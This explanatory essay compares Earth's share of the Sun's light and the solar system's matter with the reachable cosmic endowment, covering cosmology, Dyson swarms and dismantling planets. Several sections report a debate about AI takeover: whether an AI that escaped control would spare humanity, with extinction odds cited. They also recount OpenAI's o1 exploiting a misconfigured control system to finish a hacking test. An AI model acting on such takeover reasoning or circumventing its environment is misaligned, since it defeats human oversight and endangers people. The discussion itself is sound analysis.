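# Earth's share of the matter, energy and time an expanding civilization could reach

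## What is being compared, and in what units

Earth's share of the resources within human reach is the matter and energy humanity would have if it stayed on Earth for good, divided by the matter and energy a civilization starting from Earth could gather if it spread outward at close to the speed of light. On most measures, this ratio is near 10⁻³⁰.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A drop of water has a mass of about a twentieth of a gram and Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, a difference of twenty-nine orders of magnitude. If the drop were a tenth the size, the difference would be thirty. Doubling a number changes it by only 0.3 of an order, and even an error of a factor of ten can make little difference to a comparison this large. When shares are multiplied, their orders of magnitude add, so a 10⁻¹⁰ share of something that is itself 10⁻²⁰ of the whole is 10⁻³⁰ of the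 whole.

### The two outcomes

A *terrestrial reservation* is an outcome in which humanity keeps only Earth and the sunlight that falls on it. This excludes the Moon, the asteroids, the other planets and nearly all of the Sun's output, which misses Earth. People on the reservation might still be healthy, free and very rich by present standards for as long as the planet stays habitable.

The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and use. The term is common in writing about the long-term future, and its definition varies slightly. A topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as the stock of physical resources in the universe currently accessible to humanity. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment* measures it in stars, and estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 4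 × 10²⁰ of them before the expansion of space carries the stars out of reach. By either definition, the endowment is much smaller than the visible universe. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that light leaving Earth now will reach fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can see. He called the region this light can reach the affectable universe.

### Why people compare them

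The comparison goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates the loss from each year of delay in using the light of stars that are already burning. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilization could use each star to power about 10⁴² computer operations per second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these assumptions, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential human lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer can host a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss still exceeded 10¹³ potential lives per second.

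Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" concludes that humanity should put caution ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose a minute fraction of the total, while a failure to expand at all would lose nearly everything. On utilitarian grounds, the paper argues, cutting the risk of such a failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, later writers typically use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, rather than from delay, which is much closer to a comparison between Earth and everything else.

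Bostrom counts as failure any outcome, including extinction, that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. Reserving Earth for humanity plainly qualifies if humanity stays there forever. The case is less clear if an artificial intelligence takes the rest of the reachable universe, because an AI built on Earth also originated there. Whether potential is then wasted depends on whether anything the AI does with the galaxies is valuable.

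Recent attention has gone to the second case, in which an AI escapes its makers' control, gains effectively all power on Earth and begins to expand into space. It might kill everyone, or it might leave humanity the planet. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs care even slightly about human welfare, they probably keep people alive and comfortable because doing so takes so few resources, and humanity ends up with a tiny sliver of the endowment. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is more pessimistic, putting the chance of human extinction at about 25% if such a takeover happens, but it also estimates that preserving Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of those resources. In *The Sun is big,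 but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that an AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take so little.

That billionth is the fraction of the endowment an AI would give up by sparing Earth, and most of it comes from delay rather than from Earth's own share. An AI that takes care not to wreck the planet might lose a month of expansion, during which galaxies move out of reach. Ord estimates that the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, so a month's delay would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total. Earth's share of the available starlight is smaller than that by some eighteen orders of magnitude.

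### Flows and stocks

A *flow* is energy per second, measured in watts (joules per second). A *stock* is a total amount of energy, in joules, or of matter, in kilograms. A salary is like a flow and savings are like a stock, and a person can have plenty of one and little of the other.

Sunlight is a flow of energy, and Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of it. Ord puts the output of all the stars in the affectable universe at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Dividing the first by the second gives 5 × 10⁻³⁰. This ratio compares the power each civilization would have at a single moment if it were using everything in its territory. The larger figure is somewhat artificial because it describes the stars as they shine now, and even at the speed of light a civilization would need 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies.

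A question about totals brings in time as well. If each source holds steady at a power P for a duration T, then

If P is average power and T is the length of time over which it is supplied, then (Earth's total energy ÷ the endowment's total energy) = (P of Earth ÷ P of the endowment) × (T of Earth ÷ T of the endowment).

If the durations were equal, the last factor would be one and the ratio of totals would equal the ratio of powers. But Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion years (a figure from Bostrom, cited on the EA Forum), while the smallest stars burn for trillions. If the stars elsewhere kept up their present output for a trillion years, the ratio of totals would be a thousand times smaller than the ratio of powers. Their output will fall as the brightest stars burn out, so one division isn't enough to calculate the true correction.

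A kilogram of hydrogen in a distant galaxy can stay there until someone uses it, whereas starlight that nobody captures is lost. Stars also turn only a small part of their mass into light. For a civilization with better ways of getting energy from matter, the ratio of masses is therefore more informative than the ratio of power.

### The expansion of space

The size of the endowment depends on how the universe expands. Remote galaxies are receding from the Milky Way and from one another, and the farther away they are, the faster they recede. The usual explanation is that the space between them is stretching. Cosmologists track the stretching with the *scale factor*, written *a*, which is the size of space at a given time relative to its size today. It was close to 0 at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, is 1 now, and will be 2 when the distances between remote galaxies have doubled.

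The expansion of space does not stretch systems held together by gravity or another force, such as atoms, planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies. Ord compares such a system to two masses joined by a spring on a rubber sheet. If the spring is strong enough, the masses stay the same distance apart however far the sheet is stretched. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other members of its Local Group, which will remain its neighbors indefinitely, while galaxies beyond the group are moving out of reach.

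Distances that keep changing are awkward to do accounts in, so cosmologists use *comoving distance*, which is distance with the expansion factored out. Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, a review for physics teachers, give the relation as

R(t) = a(t) × r(t),

where R is the actual distance at time t and r is the comoving distance. Take a galaxy that is 5 billion light years away today. Since *a* is now 1, its comoving distance is also 5 billion light years. When *a* reaches 2 the galaxy will be 10 billion light years away, but its comoving distance will still be about 5 billion. Remote galaxies thus keep nearly fixed positions on the comoving map, and one can draw a sphere around Earth on that map and count what is inside it once, without starting again as the universe grows.

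*Dark energy* is the unidentified component of the universe that makes the expansion accelerate. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) gives its share of the universe's present energy content as about 70%, with 25% for dark matter and 5% for ordinary matter, which consists of atoms. When *a* doubles, the same matter fills eight times the volume, so its density falls to one-eighth. On the simplest account, the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands, so its share of the total climbs toward 100%, and distances between unbound galaxies eventually double about every 12 billion years.

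The endowment has a limit because light covers less comoving distance each year as the universe expands. Light always travels one light year of actual distance per year, but that is only 1/*a* of a comoving light year, or half when *a* is 2 and a thousandth when *a* is 1,000. Because *a* grows ever faster, these yearly comoving distances shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite even over infinite time. A ship can never reach a galaxy beyond that total distance, however long it travels.

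Ord's figures for the reachable region depend on *ΛCDM*, the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy never changes. Λ (lambda) is the symbol for this dark energy, and CDM stands for cold dark matter.

The number *w* is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, and in ΛCDM it is exactly −1. Measured values averaged over time are close to −1, but Lahav and Shah report that recent surveys taken together favor a *w* that varies. The evidence for this is at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, below the 5 sigma physicists require to claim a discovery.

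### Resources and value

Watts, joules and kilograms measure resources, and so does the figure of thirty orders of magnitude. A share of resources equals a share of value only if value grows in proportion to resources, so that a civilization with twice as many galaxies is twice as good. Bostrom's argument needs something close to this. Welfare has to add up across people, and a life has to count the same however late it comes and however many happy people already exist. He noted that the conclusion still holds if only one significant part of what is good adds up in this way. He also granted that extra wealth soon stops doing much for individuals today, but he doubted that this must be true of people who could use matter and energy to enlarge their minds and prolong their lives.

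A made-up case shows how much the comparison depends on the rule. Suppose that value rises with the logarithm of power, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount, and that we count from the 100 watts on which a human body runs. The sunlight falling on Earth is then about 15 tenfold steps above that level, and the starlight of the affectable universe is about 45. Under this rule the reservation has about a third of the value, though it has only 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the power.

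Some values could be fulfilled with a minute fraction of a very rich world's resources. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call these values resource-satiable. They give the example of a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year and superb healthcare for every living person. They calculate that 5% of world output would pay for the income once the economy had grown to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. Earth alone may well be able to support that much growth, since humanity now uses less than a ten-thousandth of the power Earth receives as sunlight. Under a terrestrial reservation, a person who wanted only this would lose almost nothing, but someone who wanted as many good lives as possible would lose practically everything.

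## Earth's share of the Sun's light

Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The other planets together catch a few parts in a billion, and nearly all the rest leaves the solar system. Earth's share depends only on the planet's radius and its distance from the Sun, and astronomers know both precisely.

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so light that has traveled a distance d has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with area πR², where R is the planet's radius. (The Sun lights half the globe at any moment, which is twice the area of the disc, but ground near the edge of the daylit half lies at a slant and gets weaker light.) Earth's share is therefore

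πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d².

Earth's radius, R, is 6.37 × 10⁶ meters, and its distance from the Sun, d, is 1.496 × 10¹¹ meters, so R/d is 4.26 × 10⁻⁵. The square of this ratio is 1.81 × 10⁻⁹. Earth intercepts a quarter of that, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the Sun's light.

Comparing the power Earth receives with the power the Sun emits gives the same share. Above the atmosphere, each square meter facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. Earth's disc has an area of 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square meters, so the planet intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts that the Sun emits. This checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because astronomers calculate the Sun's total output by multiplying the same 1,361 watts per square meter by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. Because that orbit is slightly oval, Earth's share rises and falls by about 3% during the year. As the Sun slowly brightens,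 Earth will intercept more power, but its share of the total will stay the same.

### What happens to the light on Earth

Averaged over the whole globe, night side included, sunlight arrives at 340 watts per square meter. Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the other 240 watts. In *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (2025), the bioinformatics scientist Sam Clamons estimates where the light goes. The atmosphere reflects or absorbs roughly half, and the ground reflects about 15% of what gets through. Clamons gives a total of 122 million gigawatts, which matches what Earth absorbs rather than what it intercepts, so the table applies those proportions to the full 174,000 terawatts. (A terawatt is 10¹² watts.)

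| | Terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sunlight reaching the ground or sea | about 87,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Energy photosynthesis stores | about 135 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Humanity's energy use, all sources | about 19 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Energy human bodies run on | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
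| Electricity from solar panels | 0.24 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The photosynthesis figure is calculated from the carbon that becomes living matter each year. According to Clamons, wild land plants account for about 50 billion tons, ocean plankton for about the same, and farms, grazing land and managed forests for about 10 billion. Sugar stores 2.8 megajoules per 72 grams of carbon, so 110 billion tons a year comes to about 135 terawatts. Clamons's own conversion gives roughly a sixth as much energy for the same carbon, apparently because of an arithmetic error. By either figure, living things store less than a thousandth of the light that strikes the planet. In most places they run short of water, nitrogen or phosphorus well before light.

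Most of the 19 terawatts of power humanity uses comes from fossil fuels. Solar panels turn about 20% of the light they absorb into electricity, so matching that supply with solar power would take about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface.

The top line of the table, which counts all the light that arrives at Earth, is the right one to compare with the endowment. The figure for the endowment counts all the light that stars emit, whether or not anyone could use it.

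### What it would cost to leave Earth its light

A *Dyson swarm*, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. A swarm around the Sun that let Earth's sunlight through would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could otherwise collect, or about 14 milliseconds of the Sun's output per year.

The builder would have to work to keep the loss that small. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth orbit faster, so a fixed hole in the swarm would drift out of line with Earth. Instead, each collector would have to turn edge-on as it passed between the Sun and Earth. The gap would also have to be large, because the Sun is too wide to treat as a point. In a swarm at half Earth's distance, a gap that left the Sun's whole face visible from Earth would have to be about 700,000 kilometers across. About five millionths of the Sun's light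 would escape through it, some 12,000 times what Earth receives. Collectors farther out could catch the light that missed the planet.

Heat is a much bigger problem. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson sphere must give off all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it sends some out in another form, such as radio waves. A swarm built inside Earth's orbit would therefore still emit the Sun's full output, but as infrared radiation. At Earth's distance, that radiation would carry 1,361 watts per square meter, the same as sunlight. If the swarm had a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, Earth would get both, about twice the power it gets now.

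This would raise the temperature at which Earth gives off heat by about 63 kelvins, according to a rough energy balance not taken from any published study. Earth absorbs 240 watts per square meter of sunlight today and would absorb nearly all of the extra 340 watts of infrared, for a total of about 580. A planet's heat-emitting temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so Earth's would go from 255 to about 318 kelvins. The greenhouse effect would keep the surface hotter still. Clamons puts the imbalance behind present global warming at 0.6 watts per square meter, less than a five-hundredth of the extra infrared.

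If the swarm had no gap to let sunlight through, Earth would be dark, but the swarm's infrared alone would keep it at about 278 kelvins by the same calculation. Photosynthesis would stop. Earth sends back into space almost exactly as much energy as it receives, and life depends on that energy arriving as visible light from the Sun's 5,800-kelvin surface and leaving as infrared, with roughly twenty low-energy photons for each high-energy one that arrives. A swarm's waste heat has already gone through most of that change from visible light to infrared.

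A swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet too. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, modeled swarms of silicon solar panels. A complete one would heat Earth by 140 kelvins, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also modeled a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 kelvins. However, pv magazine reports that it would cover only 22% of the sphere. A builder who stopped there to protect Earth would give up more than three-quarters of the electricity that a complete sphere of the same panels could supply, a far larger fraction than Earth's half-a-billionth share of the Sun's light.

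Other ways to deal with the heat would take fewer resources. The swarm's collectors and radiators could be in different places. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a swarm that sends its energy by laser to wherever the work is done, and the builder could choose places from which little heat reaches Earth. The builder could also put a film between Earth and the swarm that passes visible light and reflects infrared. If the film were three times as wide as Earth and weighed ten grams per square meter, its mass would be about 10¹³ kilograms, or a ten-billionth of the silicon in Peters's partial swarm. This rough estimate suggests that the total share given up for Earth could stay near a billionth. But the builder would have to design the swarm with Earth in mind, because the swarm's heat would overheat Earth if the builder merely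 left the planet alone.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on the subject, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reprinted from Twitter, disputes a claim he found common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They argued that the solar system is so big that superintelligent AIs would have no reason to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had $170 billion. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to a stranger who asks.

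By the same reasoning, an AI that leaves a gap for Earth ends up with slightly less energy for everything else it wants. Unless it has some wish that the gap serves, it has no reason to accept even a tiny loss. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with such a wish wouldn't need a large solar system. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. (Growing their food takes far more. The best crops store about 1% of the light that falls on them, which raises the requirement to at least 80 terawatts, still only about a two-thousandth of Earth's light.)

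Yudkowsky compares humanity trying to buy its sunlight to someone trying to get $77 out of Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault might like the cookie, but he can get one for less elsewhere. People often bring up the economic law of comparative advantage here, which the essay illustrates with two countries that each make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. One needs 26 hours of labor and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively better at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours, so even the less productive country has something to offer. But the example depends on both countries continuing to exist. It doesn't show that people could make anything with Earth's sunlight that an AI would value more than what it could make with the same light itself. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were sent to the glue factory because their work no longer covered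 the cost of their hay.

The argument also depends on the AI wanting practically all the available light. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AIs to solve hard problems, which he thinks makes them tenacious. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. He also argues, more theoretically, that an AI with a hundred goals probably has at least one that a little more energy would always help it achieve.

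The o1 episode shows that a model can persist at a task, but not that it would try to capture every last watt. Yudkowsky also cites the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn, and says that no equally simple program would win as reliably while giving pawns up. A critic countered with HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers rewarded it only for winning, and it takes longer than necessary to finish once a win is certain. But the delay doesn't reduce HexHex's reward, whereas a gap in a swarm loses energy.

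### Whether a low price is enough

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept his arithmetic, though some point out that it overstates the price, because an AI that could enclose the Sun could also go on to other stars. As a share of the starlight in the whole affectable universe, Earth's sunlight would cost Arnault less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Delaying expansion by a month would cost him about $3. If the AI had only the Sun, a carelessly designed gap in the swarm would cost him about $900,000. The two sides disagree about whether an AI that had taken over would care about people at all, and in a way that kept them alive.

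Arnault is an awkward example. Commenters under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* noted that he has given about $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. Another pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift. The essay anticipates the first objection, since Arnault gives to causes he likes and so helps only the people those causes include.

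One of the commenters also wanted Yudkowsky to answer Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had argued in earlier exchanges with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares that AIs might care slightly about humans. Christiano's evidence is that people spend far more than a millionth of their resources on creatures too weak to help or threaten them in return. Humanity spends vastly more on endangered species than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its yearly output, which is roughly $50,000. Humans are the only example so far of minds at this level, and Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that AIs learn from human writing, which might leave them with about as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses.

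Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He worries mainly about AIs fighting over power, and he thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth would threaten people well before a Dyson swarm did.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) assigns probabilities to the argument. It gives an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward it. It then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would fail, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing against rivals. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive would keep people alive. These figures, which the post describes as guesses, cover whether people would survive, not whether Earth would keep its sunlight. An AI could boil the oceans and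 still keep people in shelters, or store scans of their brains, which might take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

Soares doubts that an AI's slight concern for humans would take a form people would welcome. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he grants that horses outlived their economic usefulness because people like having them around, but says nobody knows how to make an AI feel that way about humans. The online companion to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." It argues that an AI could have many slightly human-like preferences, most of which would not lead to a slightly good future for people. The AI might care about something that resembles humans and prefer to build a better version of that.

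The sceptics have a point here, since a wish to keep actual people alive is more specific than a general fondness for things like them. But training on human language also makes actual people an unusually prominent subject, and neither side can measure which effect would be stronger. The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, raised objections both to Yudkowsky and Soares and to people who reason from today's language models.

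Another disagreement is about what "caring slightly" means. One critic of the *Notes* observed that a billionth of the reachable universe is still a galaxy or more, and that an AI's other uses for a galaxy could easily outweigh a weak preference for saving Earth. The reply was that caring slightly can also mean setting aside a small share of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be.

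An example from a comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* shows the difference between sparing Earth's sunlight and delaying expansion. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion deaths then weigh as much as 8 million stars, so the AI would readily spare Earth's sunlight, which is half a billionth of one star's output. But if the endowment holds 4 × 10²⁰ stars, a month's delay loses about 7 billion of them, so the AI would wait less than an hour to save everyone on Earth. An AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it could have would wait five years.

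## Earth's share of the solar system's matter

Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms, which is three millionths of the solar system's matter or about half of its rock. The share depends on what one counts because matter varies in composition and in how much energy it takes to obtain. Watts of sunlight are interchangeable, so Earth's share of the Sun's light has a single value.

| Total | Size in Earth masses | Earth's share |
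|---|---|---|
| The whole solar system | 333,500 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Elements heavier than helium, including those in the Sun | about 5,100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The eight planets | 447 | 0.22% |
| Elements heavier than helium, outside the Sun | about 100 | about 1% |
| The four rocky planets | 1.98 | 51% |

The planetary rows use masses from a University of Rochester table. The Sun has 99.86% of the solar system's mass, so Earth's share of the whole is tiny. Earth's share of the planets' mass is also small, because Jupiter and Saturn together have 413 times Earth's mass. Venus is the only other rocky body with a mass close to Earth's. Earth has 51% of the mass of the rocky planets, and still has 48% when every moon, the asteroids and the Kuiper belt (icy bodies beyond Neptune) are included.

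### Elements heavier than helium

Hydrogen and helium make up more than 98% of the Sun. They are good fuel, but machines, buildings and living things also need carbon, oxygen, silicon and iron. Earth consists almost entirely of elements heavier than helium, all of which astronomers call metals.

Most of the solar system's metals are in the Sun. Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, put them at 1.40% of the Sun's outer layers today and 1.49% of the gas from which the Sun formed. The second figure better describes the whole Sun, because most of the difference is metal that has since sunk deeper. At 1.49%, the Sun contains 3 × 10²⁸ kilograms of metals, or about 4,960 times Earth's mass.

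Astronomers still disagree about the percentage. A 2025 compilation that Amarsi and Grevesse compare with their own gives 1.87% for the original gas. *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025) defends the higher values by arguing that they fit models of the Sun's interior better. Amarsi and Grevesse reply that models with more metal also fail to match the measured flow of neutrinos from the Sun, so the models may be wrong in some other way. At 1.87%, Earth's share drops from one part in 5,100 to one part in 6,300, a tenth of an order of magnitude.

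Outside the Sun, the giant planets hold the most metals (elements heavier than helium). *Simultaneous Evolutionary Fits for Jupiter and Saturn Incorporating Fuzzy Cores* (2024) finds that metals make up about 14% of Jupiter and 26% of Saturn, or roughly 44 and 25 Earth masses. *Giant planet interiors and atmospheres* (2024) notes that the true totals remain unknown, even after two spacecraft measured the planets' gravity in detail. *Saturn's Formation at the Carbon Dioxide Iceline* (2026) adopts a range of 16.5 to 26 Earth masses for Saturn. Uranus and Neptune, which are mostly metals, add somewhat more than 25 Earth masses. The total outside the Sun is therefore near 100 Earth masses, give or take about ten.

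### What it takes to lift a kilogram

A kilogram of iron at the center of Jupiter is much less useful than one in an asteroid, because a builder has to raise matter out of a body's gravity to use it in space. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry 2026) lists the energy this takes for one kilogram at the surface of each body. The middle column below uses those figures, except for the Sun. The paper gives 20,000 megajoules for the Sun, but the Sun's escape speed of 618 kilometers per second implies about 190,000.

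The last column gives the energy needed to take the whole body apart, expressed as the time the Sun takes to emit that much. The entries for bodies other than Earth and the Sun are rough estimates from each body's mass and radius.

| Body | Megajoules to lift 1 kg from the surface | Sun's entire output needed to take it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 3 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 9 | 80 minutes |
| Mars | 13 | 3.5 hours |
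| Venus | 54 | 5 days |
| Earth | 63 | 7.5 days |
| Uranus | 230 | 1 year |
| Neptune | 280 | 1.5 years |
| Saturn | 650 | 20 years |
| Jupiter | 1,800 | 200 years |
| Sun | 190,000 | 26 million years |

Earth's entry comes from its gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull its matter apart permanently. This is 2.49 × 10³² joules, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second.

The Sun's entry comes from *Residence time of energy in Earth's atmosphere and in the Sun* (Osácar, Membrado and Pacheco, 2019), which adds up the pressure in a standard solar model layer by layer. Overcoming the Sun's gravity would take about 52 million years of its energy output. The energy of its moving particles provides half of that, leaving 26 million years of output to be supplied from outside. Taking the Sun apart would therefore require over a billion times as much energy as taking Earth apart,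 while yielding 333,000 times as much matter.

Dyson made an early calculation of this kind in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the 1960 paper that introduced the Dyson swarm. It treats Jupiter's mass as matter that humanity might one day use, and estimates that disassembling and rearranging the planet would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. That is about four times the binding energy in the table. Dyson later said in an interview with Web of Stories that electric currents could take a planet apart by spinning it faster and faster until its equator flies off.

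### Heat sets the pace

The figure of 7.5 days assumes that all of the Sun's output could go into dismantling Earth, with none wasted. In practice some of the energy would turn into heat, and the planet would have to radiate that heat away fast enough to keep it from destroying the machinery.

Mercury is the usual example of a planet that could be dismantled for its material. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilization might spread between galaxies, assumes that people will eventually be able to automate any task, including building more machines, so scale would not be a great obstacle. In its scenario, machines dismantle Mercury in about 31 years by turning its rock into solar collectors, which power the mining of more rock. The blogger thequantummilkman objects in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that Mercury would have to glow at 97,000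 kelvins to shed the Sun's whole output as heat, while the most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000 kelvins.

Suppose that lifting material wastes as much energy as it uses, and that the surface can't get hotter than 2,000 kelvins, near the melting point of rock and iron. Mercury then takes at least 850 years to dismantle and Earth at least 17,000. Small bodies are much quicker to dismantle because the energy needed grows with the fifth power of the radius, while the surface that sheds the waste heat grows only with the square. At equal density, a body a tenth as wide can shed the heat in a thousandth of the time. thequantummilkman suggests starting with asteroids for this reason.

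### Lifting matter off the Sun

Taking matter from the Sun is called star lifting, an idea David Criswell proposed in 1985. In the version Harry describes, a Dyson swarm focuses part of the Sun's light onto a small patch of the solar surface and heats the gas there until it escapes. By Harry's figures, using about 1% of the Sun's output this way would remove 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, a twentieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The minimum needed to lift that much gas is about 0.08% of the Sun's output, so the 1% figure allows for a good deal of waste. Another idea is to use a laser to strengthen the solar wind, the thin stream of gas that the Sun already loses.

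Most schemes for removing gas from the Sun aim to look after it rather than use it up. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated that a civilization would have to remove about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year to stop the Sun from brightening as it ages. At that rate, removing the whole Sun would take 100 billion years. Centauri Dreams' *Moving a Civilization* (2026) describes using the escaping gas to drive the Sun through space like a rocket. Gregory Benford and Larry Niven would stir up the solar surface with light from a giant reflecting bowl, and Matthew Caplan would use a Dyson swarm to power the gas removal.

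The Sun is a very poor source of metals. Its entire energy output could lift one Earth mass of gas out of it every 94 years. Only 1.4% of that gas is metal, so lifting out one Earth mass of metals would take some 6,700 years, while the same power could take Earth itself apart in 7.5 days. The solar wind escapes without any added energy, but at today's rate it would take about 14 billion years to carry away an Earth mass of metals.

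### "On Eating the Sun"

The blog post *On Eating the Sun* expects a highly advanced AI to turn at least half of the Sun into machines, fuel and supporting equipment within 10,000 years, and calls that estimate conservative. It argues that a computer's possible speed and memory depend on how much energy it contains, nearly all of which is in its mass. Someone who wants as much computation as possible therefore wants mass, and nearly all the mass within four light years is in the Sun. A kilogram of hydrogen is as useful for this purpose as a kilogram of iron. The post expects rival AIs to convert the Sun to keep up with one another, and a single AI in charge to do it to get results sooner, since it could rebuild the machines as something else later.

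Some commenters found the idea of putting out the Sun horrifying, and one doubted that any democratic society would vote for it. Another answered that the Sun's burning cannot be undone, so a conservationist should want it stopped as soon as possible. Others pointed out that an artificial light could replace the Sun for people on Earth, using less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

The physical objection was about logistics and waste heat. One commenter estimated that the Sun's binding energy equals about 20 million years of its output, and expected the job to take longer than 10,000 years however fast an AI invented the technology. The reply was only that a superintelligence would probably find a way. Another commenter complained that the whole post depended on this speed but contained little argument for it.

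Calculations support the objectors. The Sun's whole output over 10,000 years could lift about 0.03% of its mass. A builder could get more power by fusing some of the lifted hydrogen, which releases over 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it, so the energy supply isn't the limit. But removing half of the Sun in 10,000 years would take about 1,300 times its present output. If the process wasted as much energy as it used, a shell of radiators at about 120 °C would have to be 36 times as far out as Earth, beyond the orbit of Neptune. Physics doesn't forbid that, but 10,000 years looks far from conservative. The job would be much easier over a few million years.

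### What leaving Earth alone costs

If a custodian, human or AI, took everything else in the solar system and left Earth to its inhabitants, it would give up half a billionth of the Sun's light. The share of usable matter it gave up would depend on how far its industry had developed.

At the start, an expanding civilization doesn't need Earth's matter. According to IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm*, Armstrong and Sandberg considered Mercury the easiest source of material for a Dyson swarm of solar collectors. If the collectors weighed as much per square meter as a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would use about half of Mercury's mass, or less than 3% of Earth's.

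Later, the custodian might want rock to build computers or habitats. Earth is one of the largest single deposits in the solar system, and sparing it would mean giving up about half of all the rock. Mining Earth also takes more energy per kilogram than mining any other rocky body, so a builder trying to save energy would leave it until last. Uranus and Neptune hold more than 25 Earth masses of heavy material, but extracting it takes roughly four times as much energy per kilogram as mining Earth. Once that material is within reach, Earth is about 3% of what is available, or about 1% if Jupiter and Saturn are included. An AI in a hurry would therefore lose the most by sparing Earth, because its factories are already there and other rock is farther away.

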